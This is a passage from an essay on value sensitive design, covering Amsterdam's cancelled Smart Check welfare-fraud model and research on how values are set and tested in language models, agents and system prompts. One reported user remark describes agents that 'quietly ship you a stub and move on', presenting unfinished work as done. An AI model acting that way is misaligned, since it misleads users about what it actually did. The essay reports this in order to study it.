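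On bias, both accounts could be right, because the pilot was fairly small. A percentage difference between groups means little without the number of people it is based on. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would then be about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, it would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

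In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed to end the project in April 2024. The city had made it a condition for continuing that it could be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, and it could not. Groot Wassink also said that a pilot with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

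### Should the city have built it?

Welfare recipients' representatives had opposed Smart Check before any of these results. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, advised the city on welfare. Officials first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, and in March 2022 the council told them to stop. Its members thought it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor, and they worried about a lack of democratic control. They also argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing so much personal data to find them was disproportionate.

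Making the model fairer could not resolve this last objection. Even if Smart Check had made the same mistakes for every group, it would still have analysed every applicant's data to find a small minority. In legal terms, the council's objection was about proportionality, while the city's fairness tests mainly measured differences between groups.

Officials reasonably replied that caseworkers already read every application and that many people already faced pointless investigations, which the model was supposed to reduce. Investigators looked for paperwork errors as well as fraud, so 3% understates how often they might find something. But this defence depended on the model working better than caseworkers, and the pilot produced little evidence that it did.

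The city removed age and some other features in response to the council's criticism and continued with the project. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had distrusted it from the start. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant demand for documents and officials' distrust of claimants.

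In its overview, the City of Amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the project. The Participation Council influenced which features the model used, but it had no power over whether the city built the model. Design justice principles give the affected community control over the outcome, so under them the council's advice could have ended the work in 2022. Elected city councillors had little more influence before the pilot, because officials told them about it only in the month it was due to begin. The Participation Council closed in 2024.

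Its members' distrust is consistent with research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics, which found that people who depend on benefits are the most sceptical about automated welfare decisions. A survey of the general public could therefore make such a system look more acceptable than it is to the people it affects.

De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Weerts describes a similar system as an example. A wrong flag would then mostly waste an official's time, because staff would check the file before contacting anyone. Missing someone who needed help would be the more serious mistake, so developers would worry most about equal false negative rates. Applicants would have much less to fear from the model.

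### Back to the caseworkers

When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to the process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff.

One answer is that a single model makes the same mistake on every application, while caseworkers may make different ones. A city also has a particular duty to justify a new system it chooses to introduce. Neither point reduces the harm to a woman whom a caseworker wrongly sends for investigation.

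In the City of Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not entirely prevent human bias because everyone has it. A second employee already checked each decision on an application. The city would also pilot random checks alongside those prompted by a suspicion, hoping to see whether bias played a part.

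Random checks are a good idea because complaints reveal little about discrimination. According to the letter, there were 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023, but only four complaints since 2020 had descriptions that included the word "discrimination". Applicants rarely know how an official has treated anyone else, so they may be unable to tell that they were treated worse because of their sex or nationality.

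### What the Eindhoven report adds

Weerts helped research the 2021 handbook. For the 2026 report, she interviewed 14 data professionals in Dutch public and semi-public organisations and compared their methods with the law.

She concludes that fairness measures can reveal a difference that needs explaining but cannot replace the legal test. Someone still has to decide which outcome harms people, which traits matter, whom to compare and whether the difference is justified. Several of the professionals thought these choices should not be left to them. They also found it hard to explain to colleagues what an error rate means, since the same two figures, 25% and 30%, can be described as differing by five percentage points or by 20%.

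By her account of suitability, an algorithm that disadvantages a protected group and does not work is discriminatory, because an ineffective method cannot be justified by its aim. If Lighthouse Reports is right about the pilot, the city would have found it hard to defend Smart Check in court, whichever group it disadvantaged.

Weerts also explains that developers often cannot measure error rates reliably because an agency usually knows the truth only about people it has investigated. It cannot tell how many of the others had done nothing wrong. Investigating a random sample would solve this. Some of the professionals said that inspectors dislike this because most of the checks seem pointless, though the practice is becoming more common. Amsterdam's false positive share is easier to measure because it requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group, but it still depends on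 investigators judging the flagged cases fairly.

Past checks can fall very unevenly across groups. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, checked whether students who claimed to live away from their parents really did. Weerts cites an audit showing that staff had selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students.

Her strongest criticism is of methods that correct a model without finding out why it treats groups differently. There are at least three possible causes, and each needs a different response:

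| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| The model predicts less accurately for one group | Collect more cases or more useful features for that group |
| The labels reflect prejudice or measure the wrong thing | Collect new labels, with better instructions and random checks |
| The groups really differ because of inequality in society | Decide whether the difference justifies unequal treatment, and deal with its source |

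Reweighting makes the same correction whatever the cause of a disparity. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of migrants, giving those cases less weight might have made Smart Check more accurate. If migrants did make more mistakes on their forms, it would have made the model less accurate. A developer can also equalise error rates by making the model wrong more often about the better-treated group, which helps nobody. None of the 14 professionals used such corrections, and several were wary of them.

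Weerts would rather deal with the causes. For instance, some people may make more mistakes on a form because Dutch is not their first language, and a poor definition of fraud could include these mistakes. The form would then be a disaffordance, and a clearer one would help these people more than a better-balanced fraud model. One professional similarly suggested giving better information to people who often submit the wrong documents. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with the university's magazine, Cursor, Weerts said that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. She found it difficult to say whether governments should stop using algorithms to detect it.

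### Did the method fail?

Amsterdam only partly followed the 2021 handbook, although Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents it as a city that followed all the advice on responsible AI and failed anyway. The handbook's first rule is to involve the people affected from the start, but the Participation Council heard about Smart Check about two years after design began. The next rule is to find out whether an algorithm is necessary. The council disputed that it was, and the city responded mainly by changing the model.

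Amsterdam did much better on testing. It set out what the model had to achieve, measured the caseworkers' bias for comparison, let outsiders examine the system and stopped when the results were poor. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code designed to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Under the handbook, an organisation should normally abandon a system that misses its targets, so Amsterdam followed the method when it cancelled Smart Check.

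Counting both successful and cancelled models as proof that the method works would be too generous, however, because the method can also fail by giving officials false confidence, as it did in Amsterdam. The reweighted model passed the city's bias tests, and the city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte had all approved the project. The problems appeared only when the model began to select real people for investigation.

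The city might have found them earlier by running a second trial without consequences for applicants. It had tested the first model this way on recent applications. Testing the reweighted model on new ones could have shown whether the correction lasted before anyone had to let an investigator into their home.

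## Values in language models and AI agents

Amsterdam's fraud model had 15 features and one task, yet the city could not be sure that a correction made during development would last. Language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, have far more uses. An AI agent uses such a model to carry out a task in several steps, for instance by editing files and sending messages. VSD usually turns a value into a requirement that an engineer can build and test. This is hard to do for language models and agents because nobody can list everything people will ask them to do.

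### How a system can lose the values designed into it

*Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary tax office that wants to use a neural network to select tax returns for extra scrutiny. A neural network is a model made of many linked units, and training adjusts the strength of the links. The designers want the system to be free from bias, so they leave out ethnicity and proxies for it, such as postcodes. They also try to make sure the training cases are representative and free of officials' prejudices.

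The network may still treat a group unfairly by combining the remaining information into what amounts to a biased rule, although nobody wrote the rule and nobody may be able to find it by inspecting the network. Umbrello and van de Poel conclude that learning can "disembody" values, meaning that a system can lose values its designers put into it.

Software could develop unexpected biases long before machine learning, as the cash machine with long instructions did, but its designers could read what they had written. The designers of a neural network choose the data and the training method, then must test the network to find out what it has learned.

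The argument applies most directly to systems that keep learning while people use them. Many models change only when developers update them, but even a fixed model can have different effects on new people, as may have happened in Amsterdam.

Umbrello and van de Poel suggest training the tax network to be fair as well as good at finding fraud. They also propose three changes to VSD:

- Designers should add norms made for AI to the middle level of van de Poel's values hierarchy. There are seven of these, taken from earlier work on AI for social good. One is to test a system in small steps before releasing it widely, and another is to give people explanations that suit them.
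- Designers should separate the values a system promotes from those it must respect. They pursue the first kind, which come from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, as far as they can. The second kind, which include fairness and human autonomy, set limits that any acceptable design has to stay within.
- VSD should continue for as long as the system is in use, so that designers can notice unintended effects and change it.

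Under the second change, the tax office could try to recover as much unpaid tax as possible, but only with a model whose choices it can explain. Such a limit stops designers from trading a basic protection for a slightly better result. It does not help when two limits conflict, as testing for bias and protecting privacy did in the study of hiring complaints.

Umbrello and van de Poel apply their method to Corona Datenspende, an app from Germany's public health institute. In 2020 it asked volunteers to share data such as heart rate, sleep and postcode to help researchers estimate where COVID-19 was spreading. The government meant the app to be voluntary, but an employer could still have required it. Sixty Dutch experts had also warned that contact-tracing apps could make people feel safe and neglect social distancing. Developers can change the software to protect privacy, but they need to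 try the app with small groups first to find out whether users become careless.

The analysis came after the app's release, so it shows how the method would work but does not test it. Some of the worries apply to a different kind of app, since the data Umbrello and van de Poel list do not include whom a user has met.

### Reviewing values after release

A related proposal, first made for digital platforms such as Uber, adds a fourth activity, reflexivity, to VSD's three investigations. Reflexivity means asking, after release, whether the designers are still aiming at the right values. More research before release can show how people understand a value, but it cannot reveal uses nobody has thought of.

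Uber hid passengers' names from drivers until they had accepted a ride, which should have limited discrimination. But Ge and colleagues found in 2016 that drivers in Boston cancelled more than twice as often on passengers with African American-sounding names. Uber could better serve equal treatment, the value it had already chosen, by hiding names for longer. But equal treatment would not have protected the female passengers who were assaulted, so the designers needed to add another value.

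Waiting for such evidence can make a technology harder to change. When it is new, its designers can change it easily but do not know its effects, and by the time they do, people may depend on it. This is the Collingridge dilemma. To address it, the proposal recommends keeping the platform flexible and testing new features in a "moral sandbox", a closed test in which invited users are free to misbehave. It also recommends involving ethicists throughout, because the original team may be too close to its work. But a review can only help if somebody has the authority to withdraw or change the product, as Amsterdam's alderman did.

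Tests before release are not enough for a widely used language model. Suppose a developer tests a model in 1,000 conversations and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.003. The developer therefore cannot confidently rule out three serious failures in every 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a model that handles a million conversations a day would have 3,000 serious failures daily. Even this calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones.

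### What users of an AI agent write about

What users write about a system is an obvious source for reviewing it after release. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what people wrote on Reddit about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. An ordinary chatbot asked to fix a software bug returns a correction for the user to inspect, but an agent can edit the files, run the tests and save the result under the user's name before the user looks at anything. If it misunderstands the request, it may delete work or waste money.

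The researchers collected 1.1 million posts and comments written between 31 January and 26 April 2026 and used a language model to find those about the writer's own experience. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then recorded each one's main value, which part of the agent it concerned, whether the writer described the value as supported or undermined, and any consequence the writer mentioned. The final set had 73,093 posts and comments.

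Ma and colleagues used 21 values, which they sorted into six groups:

| Group | Values | Share of posts in which the value was supported |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | Autonomy, human welfare, calmness | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Transparency, meaningful human control, accountability, informed consent | 53.9% |
| Affordable operation | Affordability, resource stewardship, environmental sustainability | 47.9% |
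| Dependable operation | Dependability, trust, repairability | 46.9% |
| Bounded reach | Security, privacy, identity, property, data sovereignty, contextual integrity | 44.4% |
| Equitable access | Universal usability, freedom from bias | 42.8% |

Twelve of the values came from VSD's printed list. The researchers left out courtesy and added nine values after reading a sample of posts and earlier research. Those nine, which include dependability and affordability, accounted for 60% of the final set. This supports Le Dantec and colleagues' advice to listen to people before relying on a list, although a team using only VSD's list might have classified some complaints about cost under human welfare.

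The posts cannot show which value decided what a user handed over to the agent, because each post was assigned only one value and many describe problems that arose later. But the researchers also read 240 excerpts closely, and these give some idea of what users were weighing. Autonomy often led people to hand over more, as with one user who was getting their agent a phone number and a debit card. Worries about security led others to hand over less. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools", and another ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from their files.

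Wider access lets an agent do more useful work but also more damage, so there is probably a value tension between usefulness and safety. The study shows this tension mainly as a difference between users, and it cannot measure how often a single user felt conflicted.

Control and convenience conflicted more clearly within single accounts. One person complained that their computer kept asking for permission to do things they had already told it to do. Another ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, so the approval windows never appeared and they had to keep a browser open to approve each step. People were happier with limits they set once. One user, who had the agent contact other websites about guest articles, kept a single rule, "nothing sends without a human", and otherwise let it work.

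Costs were harder to control in advance. One user found they were paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled. Another had set an alert at 40,000 tokens (the small units of text AI companies use to measure usage), but a single short message still used more than 100,000.

Ma and colleagues' central idea, value-sensitive delegation, links a value to the condition that protects it, such as a spending limit, and to the moment when the user can still change that condition. They recommend a spending ceiling that the agent cannot exceed, instead of an alert, and access that stays narrow until the user widens it. Approval should last as long as the user intended. Users should also be able to write their own test of whether a task is finished, since some models, as one person put it, "quietly ship you a stub and move on". These recommendations are good candidates for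 design requirements in VSD, but nobody in the study tried them.

The figures only partly support the emphasis on such conditions. The value was supported in only 35.3% of posts about how the agent accounts for spending. Human oversight, which also depends on what users set up, was supported 67.7% of the time, well above the overall average of 54.6%. Its support fell to 29.4% in posts about the work of supervising the agent, which is not surprising because people who write about a burden are usually complaining.

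The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a value from the effect of the part of the agent involved. For each group, they calculated the result they would expect if its posts had matched the average for the parts of the agent they discussed. Affordable operation did 3.5 percentage points better than expected, so the researchers concluded that the problem was the accounting and not the values at stake. But this group contained 96.1% of all posts about accounting. The accounting average was therefore almost entirely the group's own result, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

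The labels also have weaknesses. Six people checked 400 of them and mostly agreed, but they could see the model's answers while deciding, and the team had developed its coding rules on the same 400 posts. The model was least reliable on rare categories. Early users who post on Reddit may also differ from other users, and some probably posted many times.

For VSD, the larger gap is that the study covers only direct stakeholders. An agent with access to its owner's email can read what other people wrote in confidence, and website owners receive automated requests without having chosen to deal with an agent. Users might mention these indirect stakeholders, but a review based on users' posts would easily miss them.

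### What people want from system prompts

OpenClaw's users could at least change many of their own settings. People have less control over a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to a model. These instructions take priority over what a user types. If a developer has forbidden copyrighted content, for instance, the model should refuse to draw Mario and Luigi no matter how the user asks.

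Developers can change these instructions in moments and often keep them secret. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok produced hate speech, which the company blamed on unauthorised changes to the prompt. xAI edited the instructions several times within a week.

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 prompts that companies had published or that people had leaked or shared online. They sorted the contents into seven topics, such as the role the model should play and how it should communicate. Then they showed examples to 109 people and asked them to rate the importance of 13 VSD values from one to five.

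Participants rated privacy highest, with an average of 4.72, followed by freedom from bias and human welfare. No value averaged below 3.32. Participants could rate every value as important without having to choose between them, so the ratings are weak evidence of their priorities.

A second task was more informative because it limited people to five values for each topic they saw. With this limit, freedom from bias ranked first and privacy third. People often chose courtesy and calmness for communication style but not for most other topics. Asking them to rank values for "the system prompt" as a whole would have hidden this difference. Courtesy is also the value that Ma and colleagues had dropped as irrelevant to delegation.

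Privacy was more prominent in the survey than in the Reddit posts from the OpenClaw study, where privacy, security and four related values together accounted for only about 10% of posts. People who choose from a list may think about what ought to matter, while people who post online often write about something that has just worked or failed. A privacy breach may also go unnoticed, unlike a large bill. A design team that counted complaints could therefore give privacy too little attention.

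Most participants (89%) wanted some transparency about the prompts, including 21% who said it depended on the situation. Many gave medical, legal or financial advice as examples. Most also wanted some influence, but only 8% wanted to edit the prompt without restriction. The most popular option, at 20%, was to set preferences without writing the instructions. One participant did not want to "act as a developer for the AI" because they could not predict the effect of their changes.

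Nearly three-quarters of participants agreed that publishing prompts could create security risks, which means many of those who wanted transparency knew it had a downside. But the participants only looked at mock-ups, and nobody measured whether they would read a prompt while doing a task. The cookie project suggests that many would click past it.

### Editors set rules for an encyclopedia's chatbot

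After a survey like this, someone else usually decides how to turn the answers into instructions. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (*Editorial Alignment*, 2026) gave part of that job to the editors of a Nordic online encyclopedia, which was developing a chatbot to answer questions using its articles. Alignment means making an AI system act as people intend or value, and here the values were those of good editing.

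Four senior editors attended each of two workshops, and three of them attended both. A project manager and one or two researchers also took part. At the first workshop, the editors worried that the chatbot would use outdated articles and that its formal style would not suit young readers. They had a sense of the right style but could not yet state it as rules, so before the second workshop the researchers gave them 20 real exchanges with a prototype and asked each editor to edit three answers of their choice.

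This produced much more specific criticism. When someone asked about train departures, the chatbot described the stations' history and geography before explaining that an encyclopedia was the wrong place to ask. An answer about a form of neurodivergence was accurate but left out context, and this omission could have strengthened existing prejudice. The editors wanted a longer answer in that case, although they generally wanted shorter ones.

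The researchers then showed the editors four answers they had generated in deliberately unsuitable styles. One imitated a social media post, with emojis, and another addressed schoolchildren as a friend would. The editors objected to chattiness, figurative language and any attempt to guess what the reader was thinking. The technique worked well, since the editors had not stated these objections when they discussed style at both workshops. Reflective Design uses unfamiliar objects for much the same purpose.

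The group eventually agreed on five values, including respect for the reader's time and a neutral tone, and on 12 rules. For example, an answer should open with a summary, define essential concepts and avoid addressing the reader directly.

The developers applied the editors' standard mainly through the instructions and material they gave the language model with each question, and through restrictions on the form of its answers. They did not change the underlying model. The chatbot now writes in the third person and begins with a summary, followed by more detail for readers who want it. Enni and colleagues report no test of how consistently the chatbot follows the 12 rules or whether readers understand its answers better.

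The editors had influence, but management owns the project and can override their standard. Management also cares more than the editors do about reaching younger and less educated readers. One editor thought it was "okay for us to require our reader put in some work". Enni and colleagues recommend making the editors co-owners, holding regular reviews, and requiring a formal editorial process before anyone overrides the standard. These changes would strengthen the editors' position against management, but readers who find the answers too difficult, such as some teenagers, would still have no say.

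In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), twelve researchers from various disciplines took part as users of language models. They kept diaries of unsuitable answers, then met in small groups to imagine better ways to respond. One proposed a world map to show when an answer relied too heavily on American sources. None of these ideas was built into a model. Some participants had no interest in learning to write better instructions, and several groups considered it reasonable not to use the model. Developers who rely on users to correct a model's values give them work that many may not want.

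### Values that developers set

The encyclopedia's editors were adjusting a model that already reflected its developer's choices. Large developers now publish some of these choices. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Anthropic's constitution sets out how its model Claude should act and why.

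OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version of the Model Spec that balanced users' autonomy with precautions against helping people cause harm. OpenAI intended it to cover every reason for refusing a request. It also endorsed intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions.

Such a balance gives direct stakeholders a good deal of influence over their own conversations. Indirect stakeholders give no instructions, so they depend on the precautions. If a landlord asks a model to write a threatening letter to a tenant, for instance, the tenant relies on OpenAI to have anticipated their interests.

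A published default can also be wrong for a particular setting. In the same earlier version, OpenAI made the default style warm and empathetic and explained how to adapt it. The encyclopedia's editors wanted nearly the opposite, and they could change the style because it was only a default. Neumann and colleagues explain that neither users nor the businesses that build on a model can override rules higher in the hierarchy.

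OpenAI has asked outsiders for their views. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot study with more than 1,000 users of an earlier version, part of an effort to measure how well the models followed the document. Each workshop had only four editors, but they wrote the rules themselves instead of reporting whether a model followed them.

Anthropic's earlier research relied on outsiders in another way. Enni and colleagues quote a paper by Bai and colleagues, who, while developing a training method called Constitutional AI, mostly let paid workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The workers' judgements shaped the model, but the workers did not have to agree on a definition or defend one. The people in the food-donation project whose answers trained models of their judgement were in a similar position, but they could inspect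 their models and helped to set the voting weights.

When a company publishes the rules for its model, critics can quote a rule, show that the model breaks it, or argue that the rule is wrong. This is not easy when the rules are in a secret prompt. The company still decides whether to change anything. Businesses and many individual users who disagree can switch to another model, but job applicants and benefit claimants can't switch when someone else uses the model to assess them.

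### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

A list of values matters only if it changes what the model does, no matter who wrote it. Developers can put rules in a prompt, as the encyclopedia did, or train the model to follow them. Either way, they can test the model in only a small share of the situations where it will be used.

Developers commonly combine many people's preferences into one signal and train a model to satisfy it. Arzberger and colleagues argue that a model trained this way cannot recognise when behaviour that is reasonable in general is wrong for a particular setting. They expect it to become less reliable as its users and their situations differ more from those in the training data.

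The participants' diaries contain possible examples. One researcher asked broadly for publications on antislavery movements and got mostly American material. Another asked for advice on handling distress among participants, and the model's answer was that excluding people in a mental health crisis did not fit a study of lived experience. Both answers might have looked helpful to someone outside the field. The diaries cannot show whether training caused these problems.

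In terms of Van de Poel's values hierarchy, training a model only on examples of good answers can be compared to giving an engineer a list of requirements without the values behind them. The engineer can meet every requirement and still have no guidance when something new comes up. A document that gives reasons as well as rules, as Anthropic's constitution does, might therefore help a model handle new situations. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on examples alone and another on examples and reasons, then comparing them in situations new to both.

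Written instructions for models also need testing, but Neumann and colleagues point out that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of how their system prompts affect a model's behaviour. Without such results, critics cannot tell how far a model follows its developer's stated values.

A VSD team should test a requirement on cases that differ from the training examples. For example, an agent trained not to reveal medical information in conversation may pass thousands of similar tests and still attach a patient's record to an email, because neither the training nor the tests included email. Preferably, the test cases should be written by people who did not write the training examples.

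Stakeholders could write some of the tests. The encyclopedia's editors were better at recognising a bad answer than at describing a good one in advance, and they could look for new failures each time the developer updated the model. Patients could do the same for the medical agent. Stakeholders would be most useful if they could also delay an update that failed.
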